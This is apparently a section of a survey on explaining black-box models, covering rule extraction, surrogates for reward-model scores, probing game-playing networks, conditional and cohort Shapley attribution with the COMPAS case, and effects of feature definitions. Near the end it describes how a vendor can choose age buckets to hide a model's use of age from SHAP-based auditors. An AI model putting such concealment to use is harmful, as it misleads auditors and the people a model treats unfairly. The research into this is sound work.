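*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, a method that lets the user choose which features divide the inputs into groups. Its rules have two levels. The outer conditions define a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules state which label the model gives to which members of that group. If a doctor names exercise and smoking, MUSE uses only those two features in the outer conditions. The inner rules can use any other feature in the data, so an important feature that the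 doctor didn't name can still appear.

MUSE first collects conditions that hold for at least 1% of the cases. It then combines them into rules whose predictions differ from the model's as rarely as possible, while also trying to keep the rules few and short, avoid overlap between them, and cover most of the cases. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so MUSE uses an approximate search.

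The researchers measured fidelity as the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same label. For a neural network that diagnoses depression, trained on records of about 33,000 people, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule. The other rule-based methods needed at least 20. In a study with 33 participants, people answered questions about the model using rules from one of three methods:

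| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, no features named | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

Another 11 participants got MUSE rules whose outer conditions used the features mentioned in the question. They answered 98.3% correctly, in 78 seconds on average. The researchers had matched the rules to the question, so this is roughly the best case, in which a user already knows which features to name. The study marked answers against the rules, not the network's output. At a fidelity of 80%, someone who understands the rules perfectly would still mispredict the network's label in one case in five.

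Users can also supply the features. In *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022) build concepts such as obesity, hypertension and fitness from the raw columns of medical records, guided by labels from clinicians. They then fit a simple model on these concepts to approximate the black box near one patient. They warn that asking about a particular set of concepts can bias an explanation towards that set and miss the right concepts.

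### What predicts a reward model's score

Reward models suit surrogates well because they score an answer to a prompt with a single number, and people have many hypotheses about what raises it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested one of these hypotheses with a simple feature, the sentiment of a single token. Ten reward models scored single tokens as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Each token's sentiment came from two lists compiled by human experts, one that marks words as positive or negative and one that rates them from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher, as expected for that prompt. Less predictably, in eight of the ten models the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, a difference that a single coefficient for sentiment would have hidden.

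Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used a much longer list of features in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained small reward models on PRISM and Community, two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. For every answer they computed 84 features, including length, complexity, emotions, politeness, flattery, and compliance or refusal. The surrogate used the difference in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer to predict how likely a reward model was to rank the pair correctly.

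On a held-out fifth of the pairs that the reward models hadn't seen in training, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.52 on PRISM and 0.38 on Community. These scores don't reflect the text features alone, because the researchers also included other information, such as how strongly the user preferred one answer. On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 chatbots had written each answer. A reward model never receives this information and can only respond to the chatbots' characteristic styles, so the chatbot's identity is a proxy for properties of the text that the other features didn't fully capture.

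Verhoeven and colleagues used a small neural network as their surrogate. It can represent interactions between features but has no coefficients to read directly, so they needed a second explanation method, SHAP with conditional attribution, to explain it. This adds a step at which credit can pass from a feature to its proxies.

Some apparent faults in reward models, such as favouring long answers, may accurately reflect the human preferences they were trained on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) applied a regression of the same kind to people's ratings of chatbot answers. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for the chatbot and the order of presentation, an increase in length of one standard deviation went with ratings 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings went with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

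In the same study, length had the largest coefficient, yet adding length, formatting and refusal wording raised R² only from 0.195 to 0.231, so a large coefficient can be misleading when read without R². The coefficients also depended on the inputs. The coefficient of length was only 1.8 in later turns, where people compared two answers from the same chatbot, and it was higher for long prompts and controversial topics.

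Overlap between features can also appear in measures of accuracy. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four features as extra inputs. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores above a randomly chosen rejected one. Their best model had a ROC-AUC of 0.74 without the extra features. Adding length alone raised it by 0.03, toxicity alone by 0.06, refusal alone by 0.02, and similarity between the prompt and the answer alone by 0.05. These gains sum to 0.16, but adding all four features together raised it by only 0.10. This suggests that the features partly carry the same information, although gains in ROC-AUC needn't add up even for unrelated features.

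Developers can also use such associations to change a reward model. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add a training penalty for the squared correlation between the reward and each unwanted feature, such as length or flattery. The squared correlation is the R² of a linear surrogate that uses only that feature, so the penalty pushes the reward model towards scores that such a surrogate cannot predict. A reward model could still avoid this penalty if it used the feature nonlinearly, for example by rewarding medium length. They also add a second penalty, based on how much the two answers in a pair differ in these features.

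### Features that another language model scores

Some features in these studies follow a written rule. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the refusal feature is 1 if the answer matches a fixed pattern of phrases, and another feature counts words in capital letters, such as "NASA". A reader can inspect these definitions, and the same text always gets the same value. But the refusal pattern can miss a politely worded refusal or flag an answer that only quotes a refusal.

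Nobody has a reliable rule for measuring flattery, so researchers use a language model to rate it. That model then becomes part of the feature's definition, and the explanation of one black box depends on a second one. If its ratings of the same input vary from run to run, $c(x)$ isn't a fixed function of the input.

Scoring errors also shift credit between features. Suppose a reward model's output is twice an answer's politeness, measured in standard deviations, and the scorer adds random errors with a quarter of the variance of true politeness. A surrogate that uses only the scored politeness gives it a coefficient of 2/1.25 = 1.6 instead of 2. If polite answers tend to be longer and the list includes length, the surrogate attributes some of the missing effect to length, because a program counts words without error. A surrogate that mixes scored features with features computed by rule therefore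 tends to give the rule-computed ones too much credit.

The scorer may also share the black box's mistakes. If both score long answers higher, the helpfulness scores will predict the reward very well, even if neither responds to real helpfulness. To guard against such problems, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used one language model to supply the rewards for training chatbots and a different one, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. They also compared these ratings with those of three human annotators. The human comparison is the stronger check, because different language models learn from similar texts and may make the same errors.

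### Looking for a feature inside the network

All of these surrogates use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the network's internal values can reverse the regression and predict a feature from those values, which is called *probing*. Probing is not strictly a black-box method, and it can find only features that someone has defined. McGrath and colleagues also searched AlphaZero's internal values for patterns without human definitions.

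They fitted a separate linear model, the *probe*, for each chess concept, each of the network's 20 main blocks and each saved version, using the internal values after that block. A penalty set most of the probe's weights to zero, so that it would reveal structure in the network and not learn complicated relationships of its own. The probe could barely predict Stockfish's total score early in the network's training, but from 64,000 steps on, it reached an R² above 0.75 after the tenth block.

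A high R² needs to be compared with a baseline, because the network's input already contains all the information about every concept. The blocks can only make that information easier for a linear probe to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input. Those probes could already read each side's piece counts, so finding the counts later in the network doesn't show that the network computed them. Probes predicted more accurately from later blocks whether the opponent threatened mate, which suggests that the network computes this step by step.

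The probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore the pending capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the next capture into account. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the first combination of concept, block and saved version they tried, which makes a lucky find less likely. However, they expect that many errors of other probes are just failures of the probe.

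Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, add a step that connects the feature to the output. Their network classifies small images of breast tissue as tumour or not. The features are measurements of the cell nuclei, including average area, shape and three standard measures of texture. Their procedure was as follows:

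1. They measured the nuclei in 300 images in which annotators had marked the boundaries of the nuclei.
2. They fitted a linear regression from the network's internal values at one layer to each measurement. The coefficients form a vector $v$, the *regression concept vector*, which points in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest.
3. For 300 other images, they computed how the network's output changes if its internal values $\Phi$ move slightly in that direction:
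$$S=\frac{\partial f}{\partial \Phi}\cdot v.$$

A positive $S$ means that moving towards a higher measurement makes "tumour" more likely. $S$ was positive in 75% of the images for texture contrast, which is high if neighbouring pixels differ a lot, but in only 10% for texture correlation, which is high if neighbouring pixels have related brightness. The researchers combined the R² from step 2 with the average and spread of $S$ into one relevance score, scaled so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1. Texture correlation scored −1 and contrast 0.25. The importance of contrast agrees with pathologists' grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality.

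With so many internal values and only 300 images, a regression can find a meaningless direction. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation 30 times and tested whether the relevance scores differed reliably from zero. They did for nucleus area and all three texture measures, but not for two shape measures. Even for the features with reliable scores, step 3 changes the network's internal values, not the nuclei in an image. The direction for contrast may also represent other properties that tend to accompany it.

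### Information that a network holds but may not use

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Suppose an essay grader has two internal values, the word count $z_1$ and the number of errors $z_2$, and outputs $70-2z_2$. A probe recovers the word count with an R² of 1, but the score doesn't depend on $z_1$. Larger networks can also carry unused information. In AlphaZero, probes predicted Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance best from an early block and much less accurately from later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

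*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines probes with tests of behaviour. It studies an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells of a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex players know several useful patterns. In a *bridge*, for example, two pieces of one colour don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, which connects the pieces.

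For each of nine patterns, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards to distinguish boards that contain the pattern from boards on which its pieces are scattered. As a control, they shuffled the cells in the same random way on every board and trained new probes. The shuffle keeps the information but destroys its meaning in the game. They counted only the accuracy above that of the control probes.

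The behavioural tests used 100 boards built for each pattern. For a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the program used all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The probes for such patterns were also weaker. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result, so it may fail this test even if it can recognise a dead cell.

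The tests also showed that play improved before the probes did during training. Apparently, the search that runs on top of the network found the right moves first, and the network then learned them from the search. At that stage, probing the network alone would have missed a pattern that the whole program was already using.

Passing a behavioural test doesn't prove that the network uses a particular pattern either. Lovering and colleagues point out that a network could pass all the tests for connecting patterns with one general strategy, interrupting the opponent's chain when it is about to win. They also did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board leads to a mistake on that board. The behavioural tests don't require access to the network, but they do require specially constructed boards. These are easy to construct for a bridge, which is a fixed arrangement of pieces,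 but much harder for a feature such as king safety.

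## Dividing credit among features using only real inputs

A surrogate needs a formula for how the features combine, such as a weighted sum, and its explanation is only as good as that formula. Conditional attribution uses the same data (real inputs, their features and the model's recorded outputs) but assumes no formula for how the features combine. It averages the model's outputs on inputs that resemble the one being explained, then applies the Shapley formula to these averages.

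Let $x$ be the case to explain, $X$ an input drawn at random from the data, and $c_j$ the features on the list. The value of a subset $S$ of the features is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid c_j(X)=c_j(x)\text{ for every }j\text{ in }S\bigr],$$

the average output among inputs that match the case on every feature in $S$. As with a surrogate, any quantity that a program can compute can serve as a feature.

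The credits always sum to $v(\text{full list})$ minus the average output. If the features on the list determine the output, this sum equals $f(x)$ minus the average. Otherwise, the residual $f(x)-v(\text{full list})$ isn't credited to any feature, as with the 3 points left over for the essay that scored 77.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

In the earlier example of waist and BMI, now at half the scale, the model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Both features are standardised (measured in standard deviations from the average) and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The case to explain has the value 1 on both.

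| Features counted | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

The interventional values are 1 and 0. If the correlation is $\rho$ and the case has values $a$ and $b$, the same calculation gives conditional credits of $\phi_1=a-\rho b/2$ and $\phi_2=\rho b/2$. With $\rho=0.8$, $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is average, yet feature 1 gets −0.4 and feature 2 gets 0.4. Someone who knew only feature 2 would expect an output of 0.8, and learning feature 1 would correct that to 0. Each credit is the change in expected output from learning that feature, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be learned, so feature 2's credit doesn't measure how the model uses it.

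In this example, a feature's conditional credits average to zero over the whole data set. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, divide the variance of the output instead, so $v(S)$ is the variance that the features in $S$ explain. For this model the ignored feature gets $\rho^2/2$, which is 32% of the variance at a correlation of 0.8, and feature 1 gets the other 68%.

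### Cohort Shapley

With real data, the simplest way to compute $v(S)$ is to look up the matching cases. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, turned this into a method called *cohort Shapley*:

1. For each feature, define which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes/no feature, this usually means an equal value. For a number, it can mean a value within a fixed distance, within a percentage, or in the same range.
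2. For each subset $S$ of the features, gather everyone who is similar to the target on all features in $S$, whatever their other features. This group is the *cohort*. The cohort for the empty subset is the whole data set, and no cohort is ever empty, because the target belongs to all of them.
3. Average the recorded predictions in each cohort. The result is $v(S)$.
4. Apply the Shapley formula. With many features, draw random orders instead, narrow the cohort by one feature at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the average when its turn comes.

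These steps don't require running the model. An investigator needs only a table of features and predictions, so the method also works for proprietary models that outsiders can't query. A model also can't look better under this method by behaving well only on artificial inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) cites an attack of this kind, in which a model that treats real people unfairly appears fair under LIME and SHAP.

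The 2023 paper illustrates the calculation with three yes/no features, coded 0 and 1, and a model that outputs $c_1-2c_2$. The target has the value 0 on all three features, so its output is 0. If the data contain each of the eight possible combinations once, the average output is −0.5, and the credits are −0.5, 1 and 0. The third feature gets nothing, since the model ignores it and it is independent of the other two. Now suppose the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible, which leaves seven rows:

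| Cohort similar on | Rows | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | −0.43 |
| $c_1$ | 4 | −1 |
| $c_2$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| $c_3$ | 3 | −0.33 |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| $c_1$ and $c_3$ | 2 | −1 |
| $c_2$ and $c_3$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The credits become −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The third feature changes the average only when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and it then raises the average from −0.43 to −0.33. The model is the same as before, but with the row missing, the third feature now carries a little information about the other two.

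### Race in the COMPAS predictions

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues published its ratings for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the tool was biased against Black people. COMPAS did not use race as an input. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) applied their method to 5,278 Black and White defendants from these data. They counted the top six of ten risk levels as predictions of reoffending and used five features: race, gender, age in three bands, prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony.

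The credit for race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. The average credits, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Feature | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| Prior arrests | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| Age | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Felony charge | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Gender | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Sum | +9.8 | −14.8 |

Each sum measures how far the share of predicted reoffenders in a group is above or below the share among all defendants. Race gets about two thirds of both sums. Within each group, the credits for race all have the same sign, while those for prior arrests largely cancel because some defendants have many prior arrests and others none. Race's larger share of the sums therefore doesn't mean that it is more important than prior arrests for an individual prediction.

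Race could receive credit even if COMPAS does not infer it. The tool uses more inputs than the five features in the data, and race may stand in for any of the missing inputs. The broad age bands can also shift credit to race. For example, if Black defendants in the band from 25 to 45 are younger on average than White defendants in the same band, race gets some of the credit for the effect of age.

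The method needs only a list of numbers, so it can also explain the tool's errors. Mase and colleagues subtracted the prediction (1 or 0) from the outcome, which was 1 if police arrested the defendant again within two years. They report in the later paper that the average credit for race was then −3.6 points for Black defendants and +5.4 points for White defendants. Black defendants were thus rearrested less often than predicted, and White defendants more often. The credit for gender was even larger for women, at −8.2 points. Gender had almost no credit in the predictions but a credit of −8.5 points for women in the rearrests, so the tool appears to have missed a real difference between men and women.

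When the researchers randomly reweighted the defendants 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, the average effects of race on the errors were still clearly different from zero. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They consider the data probably inadequate for judging the tool, and they note that adding a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

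### Small cohorts and the choice of similarity

The COMPAS features allow only 120 combinations, with about 44 defendants per combination on average. Ten features with five levels each would allow nearly 10 million combinations, so most cohorts narrowed by all ten features would contain only the target.

Numerical features run out of matches even faster. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the two standardised features from above, and values within 0.1 of the target's count as similar. If the target's value on feature 1 is 1, about 48 cases match it on that feature and about 6 match it on both. With a third, unrelated feature, usually no other case would match the target on all three. A wider range includes more cases, but they resemble the target less. If values within 1 standard deviation count as similar, the cohort for feature 1 has about 477 members, but their average output is only 0.72,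 compared with 1 for the target.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes the narrow extreme, where no other case shares any of the target's exact values. Matching on a single feature then leaves only the target, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. For a model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the features was enough to produce this result.

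A target that is alone in the last cohort also has no residual, because the average of one prediction is that prediction. The credits then sum to $f(x)$ minus the overall average prediction, even if the features are far from determining the output. A zero residual is therefore informative only if the last cohort has other members.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting patients as similar if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. They got different attributions from the two widths and saw no clear way to choose between them. Mase and colleagues accept that defining similarity is a burden on the user, but argue that it is at least a visible one, since a person can ask who a defendant was compared with and dispute the answer one feature at a time. For numerical features, they point to related statistical problems in which dividing the values into more than about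 five or ten ranges brought little benefit.

### Estimating the averages

Instead of looking up matching cases, one can estimate $v(S)$ with a statistical model that learns from all the data. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish two approaches:

- **Monte Carlo methods** estimate how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. They then draw values for the unknown features, run the model on the completed inputs and average its outputs.
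- **Regression methods** train a second model to predict $f(x)$ from the features in $S$ alone. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

Regression is the natural choice for hand-defined features because it needs only the features and recorded outputs of real inputs. A Monte Carlo method could draw a plausible error count for a 500-word essay, but that would not produce an essay for the grader to score. In effect, regression fits a surrogate to every nonempty subset of the features, which means 1,023 surrogates for ten features.

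Training this many flexible models can take days. Olsen and Christensen therefore tested TabPFN, a *tabular foundation model*, which is a large neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of examples and some new rows, it predicts the outcomes for the new rows without further training, so the same network can serve every subset of features.

In simulations with known Shapley values, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did better still, but only as long as the simulated data were close to normal. For real data, the true values are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of $v(S)$. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a few features rarely determine the output, so the numbers are comparable only within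 a row:

| Data | Model to explain | Assuming independent features | TabPFN, best version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish), 8 features | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | Linear | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine, 11 features | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

The abalone measurements are strongly correlated, and ignoring the correlation makes the error about eight times as large. On this dataset, TabPFN was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, though on faster hardware. On the diabetes dataset, ordinary linear regression was almost as accurate and took two seconds.

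For wine, TabPFN's error was 80% larger than that of regressions with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN's disadvantage on such models marginal, which fits a fourth data set, on income, but not the wine data. They attribute the pattern to the type of model, since a random forest's output changes in jumps, which other tree-based methods reproduce best. An investigator who knows nothing about the inside of a black box can't choose a method on that basis, but can compare the errors of several methods in the same way.

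### Whether an ignored feature should get credit

Better estimates don't settle whether feature 2 should get its 0.4. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a defect. Their diabetes model was linear and used only three of the ten available features: BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional attribution also gave credit to the other seven. If a regulator requires a model to ignore a feature, and the model does ignore it, an auditor who sees credit for that feature could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

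Shapley's theorem guarantees that a feature that contributes nothing gets no credit, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this guarantee concerns contributions to $v$, not $f$. A feature that $f$ ignores can still get credit, because it can change the conditional average and so contribute to $v$.

They show that a feature the model does use can also get misleading credit. Let $f=100x+y$, and let the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) of $x$ and $y$ be equally common, with outputs of 101, 100 and 1. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by one point, but the credit for $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so anyone who learns that $y=0$ can infer that the output is 100. Someone who took the credits as effects would think that raising $y$ lowers the output.

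Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to choose a baseline case and replace the target's features with the baseline's. A feature the model ignores then always gets zero credit. The baseline can also be chosen so that the explanation credits only things the reader can change. For example, if the baseline has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, age gets no credit. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and the model has to process mixtures of two cases, which may be unrealistic.

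Mase, Owen and Seiler argue that it is sometimes desirable to credit a feature the model ignores. If a redlining lender's model uses postal codes but never receives race, interventional attribution gives race zero credit, so the lender would automatically pass an audit based on that method. Conditional attribution can give race credit if an investigator adds race to the feature list. Mase and colleagues concede that this credit would be useless as advice, since changing a feature the model ignores can't get anyone a loan.

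In the original paper, they also argue that conditional credits are more stable when a model picks one of several closely related features more or less by accident, as the drug-response model does. Interventional attribution credits whichever feature the model happened to pick, whereas cohort Shapley gives identical features the same credit if their similarity rules are also identical.

The two sides are answering different questions, as distinguished earlier. One is about the effect of changing a quantity, and the other is about what knowing it reveals. Mase and colleagues say that cohort Shapley measures whether learning a person's value for a feature is informative about the prediction, not whether a Black defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been White. Neither answer is wrong, but both are easy to misuse. A lender may be redlining even if race gets zero interventional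 credit. Positive conditional credit doesn't prove redlining either, because a lender who uses postal codes for a legitimate reason may produce the same numbers.

Conditional credit also depends on which other features are on the list, because related features share credit. In the example with two features, adding an exact copy of feature 2 would lower feature 2's credit from 0.4 to 0.27. A lender could similarly make race look less important by listing several features that correlate with it.

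The objection to crediting ignored features can't apply literally to most hand-defined features. A jet classifier receives detector cells, not a jet mass, so crediting only the model's own inputs would exclude every feature on the list. Conditional credit for mass means only that the classifier's outputs vary with mass among real jets.

### Measuring one yes/no feature at a time

A simpler approach measures how closely one feature is associated with the model's answers, without dividing credit among features. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derive such measures from three requirements. The model's answer $h(x)$ is +1 for yes or −1 for no. A concept is any function $c(x)$ of the input that is +1 if the concept is present, −1 if it is absent, and in between if it is partly present.

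1. **Linearity.** The measure is a sum over the inputs, and each input's contribution depends only on its own answer, concept value and probability.
2. **Recursivity.** Splitting an input into two that have the same answer and concept value, and that share its probability, leaves the measure unchanged.
3. **Similarity.** An input contributes more the closer its concept value is to the model's answer.

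The first two requirements imply that the measure has the form $\sum_x p(x)\,s(h(x),c(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the input. The third leaves several choices for $s$, and Feng and colleagues propose three measures. To illustrate them, suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs and labels 100 of them "zebra". Stripes appear in 95 of those 100 and in 105 of the other 900.

| Measure | Definition | Value for stripes |
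|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,c(x)]$ | (890 − 110)/1,000 = 0.78 |
| Class-conditioned | $\mathbb{E}[c(x)\mid h(x)=1]$ | (95 − 5)/100 = 0.90 |
| Concept-conditioned | $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=1]$ | (95 − 105)/200 = −0.05 |

Feng and colleagues interpret the class-conditioned measure as the concept's *necessity* for the answer and the concept-conditioned measure as its *sufficiency*. In this example, stripes are nearly necessary for the answer "zebra" but not sufficient, because slightly more than half of the striped photographs get the answer no.

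The three requirements don't account for how common the answer and the concept are, which can mislead. A concept that occurs in none of the photographs, such as a spaceship, matches all 900 of the model's negative answers and gets a symmetric score of 0.80, higher than stripes. A concept that occurs in all of them, such as daylight, would get a perfect necessity score of 1. Conditional attribution avoids this by subtracting the average output. The concept-conditioned measure equals $v(S)$ when stripes are the only feature in $S$ and the photograph has them. The average answer is −0.80, so stripes would get a credit of 0.75 and daylight would get zero.

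Comparing two models on the same photographs also largely removes the problem, since the concepts are then equally common for both. Feng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on photographs in which people had labelled 64 concepts. Both models classified 87% of the photographs correctly. The photographs that the random forest labelled "cat" more often showed a tail, a torso or legs, while those that the logistic regression labelled "cat" more often showed eyes. Leather was more strongly associated with the answer "chair" in the random forest than in the logistic regression or the true labels. This suggests that the forest may have learned a shortcut, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

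## How the definition of a feature changes its attribution

A feature's attribution depends on the whole feature list. Splitting a feature in two, merging its categories or rounding its values can change every credit on the list, even though the model and the input stay the same. Adding a copy of a correlated feature had this effect on conditional credits, but credits can also change when no features are correlated.

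Suppose an essay grader adds 6 points if an essay both states a thesis and gives a full reference for its main source, and otherwise adds nothing. For an essay that does both, whichever feature is added second brings all 6 points, so averaging over the two orders gives the thesis and the reference 3 points each. Now suppose an investigator replaces "full reference" with two features, "names the author" and "gives the year", which together make a full reference. All three features are necessary, and each is added last in a third of the orders, so each gets 2 points. The thesis loses a point and the reference gains one only because the investigator described the reference in more detail. If the reference were split into $k$ necessary parts, the thesis would get $6/(k+1)$ points.

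Splitting a feature can also move credit the other way. Suppose another grader accepts a reference with either an author or a year, and the essay's reference has both.

| Grader's rule for a reference | Credit to thesis before the split | Credit to thesis after | Credit to author and year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and year both necessary | 3 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Either one sufficient | 3 | 4 | 1 + 1 |

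The shifts in the table come from the interaction between the thesis and the reference. If a grader gave 3 points for each, regardless of whether the other was present, the thesis would keep its 3 points however finely the investigator divided the reference.

One remedy is to average only over the orders in which the author and the year are adjacent. The thesis then comes before both as often as it comes after both, and its credit returns to 3. But the investigator still has to decide which features belong together.

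The scale of a feature can also affect its attribution. Measuring length in hundreds of words multiplies its coefficient in a linear surrogate by 100 but leaves its credit unchanged. Using the logarithm of the word count changes the credit, because the surrogate then assigns the same effect to an increase from 200 to 400 words as to one from 400 to 800. In cohort Shapley, the scale affects which cases count as similar. For a 200-word essay, "within 50 words" means 150 to 250 words and "within 10%" means 180 to 220.

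### Ages in buckets and merged categories

Analysts often sort a numerical feature into ranges, or *buckets*. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.1 points to an applicant's score for each year of age, and the average applicant is 44. An applicant aged 30 gets an interventional credit of −1.4 for age. The lender then divides the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", and replaces each age with the average in its bucket, 38 or 62. The explanation method now runs the model with an age of 38 for this applicant, so the credit shrinks to 0.1 × (38 − 44) = −0.6. For an applicant aged 48, the credit changes sign, from 0.4 to −0.6.

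In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured such effects on two prediction tasks with 2018 census data from Virginia. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using 8 features of 46,144 people. The other was to predict whether a person has public health insurance, using 16 features of 25,524 people. They built the models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

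In some experiments, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person in the income data, they sorted age into 12 equal-width buckets and replaced each age with the median of its bucket. Age fell from first to fifth in importance. The size of the change in its credit is unclear because a caption gives a fall from 0.99 to 0.37, but the text gives the original value as −0.59.

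In other experiments, they trained a new model for each version of the feature. With 5 or 10 buckets, the rank of age changed by as much as 20 places for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. These results are weaker evidence about explanations, because a model trained on five age buckets has less information about age and may rely on it less. The 20-place shift also depends on how the researchers defined the other features. The income data have only 8 features, so age could move 20 places only because the ranking counts each category, such as each occupation, as a separate feature.

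Merging categories can have an even larger effect. Hwang and colleagues kept the model for the insurance task fixed and put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another. The importance of race fell close to zero. They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that merging dilutes it.

For example, suppose a model adds 2 points for White applicants and nothing for others, race is unrelated to the other features, and 70% of applicants are White, 20% Black and 10% from other groups. Race contributes 1.4 points on average, so a Black applicant's race gets a credit of 0 − 1.4 = −1.4. If the explanation merges White and Black applicants into one category, the average contribution in that category is 1.4/0.9 = 1.56. The same applicant's race then gets a credit of 1.56 − 1.4 = +0.16, even though the model disadvantages the applicant as much as before.

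### Choosing a definition to hide a feature

A company could choose its buckets to hide its use of a feature. Hwang and colleagues describe a vendor who wants to use age in a model without an auditor noticing. The auditor can run the model and computes SHAP values from the processed data, but has no part in preparing that data.

The vendor searches for the bucket boundaries that push age as far down the ranking as possible. Hwang and colleagues made 300 attempts using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. To keep the explanation plausible, they required its credits to add up to the model's original decision about as often as with buckets of equal width.

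The chosen boundaries mostly hid age better than equal-width buckets did. They also lowered age's average rank compared with using no buckets, although this drop shrank as the number of buckets grew and the search became harder. On the income task, the credits matched the model's decision for 89% of people when age had two buckets and 95% when it had seven. On the insurance task, the figures were 94% and 97%. With merged race categories, the credits matched the decision for at least 98% of people on both tasks.

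This agreement is a weak safeguard because it covers only the yes-or-no decision. In the lending example, the buckets raise the 30-year-old's score by 0.8 points, which leaves the decision unchanged unless the score was close to the threshold. An auditor who also had the raw ages could run the model on both versions of the data and compare the scores.

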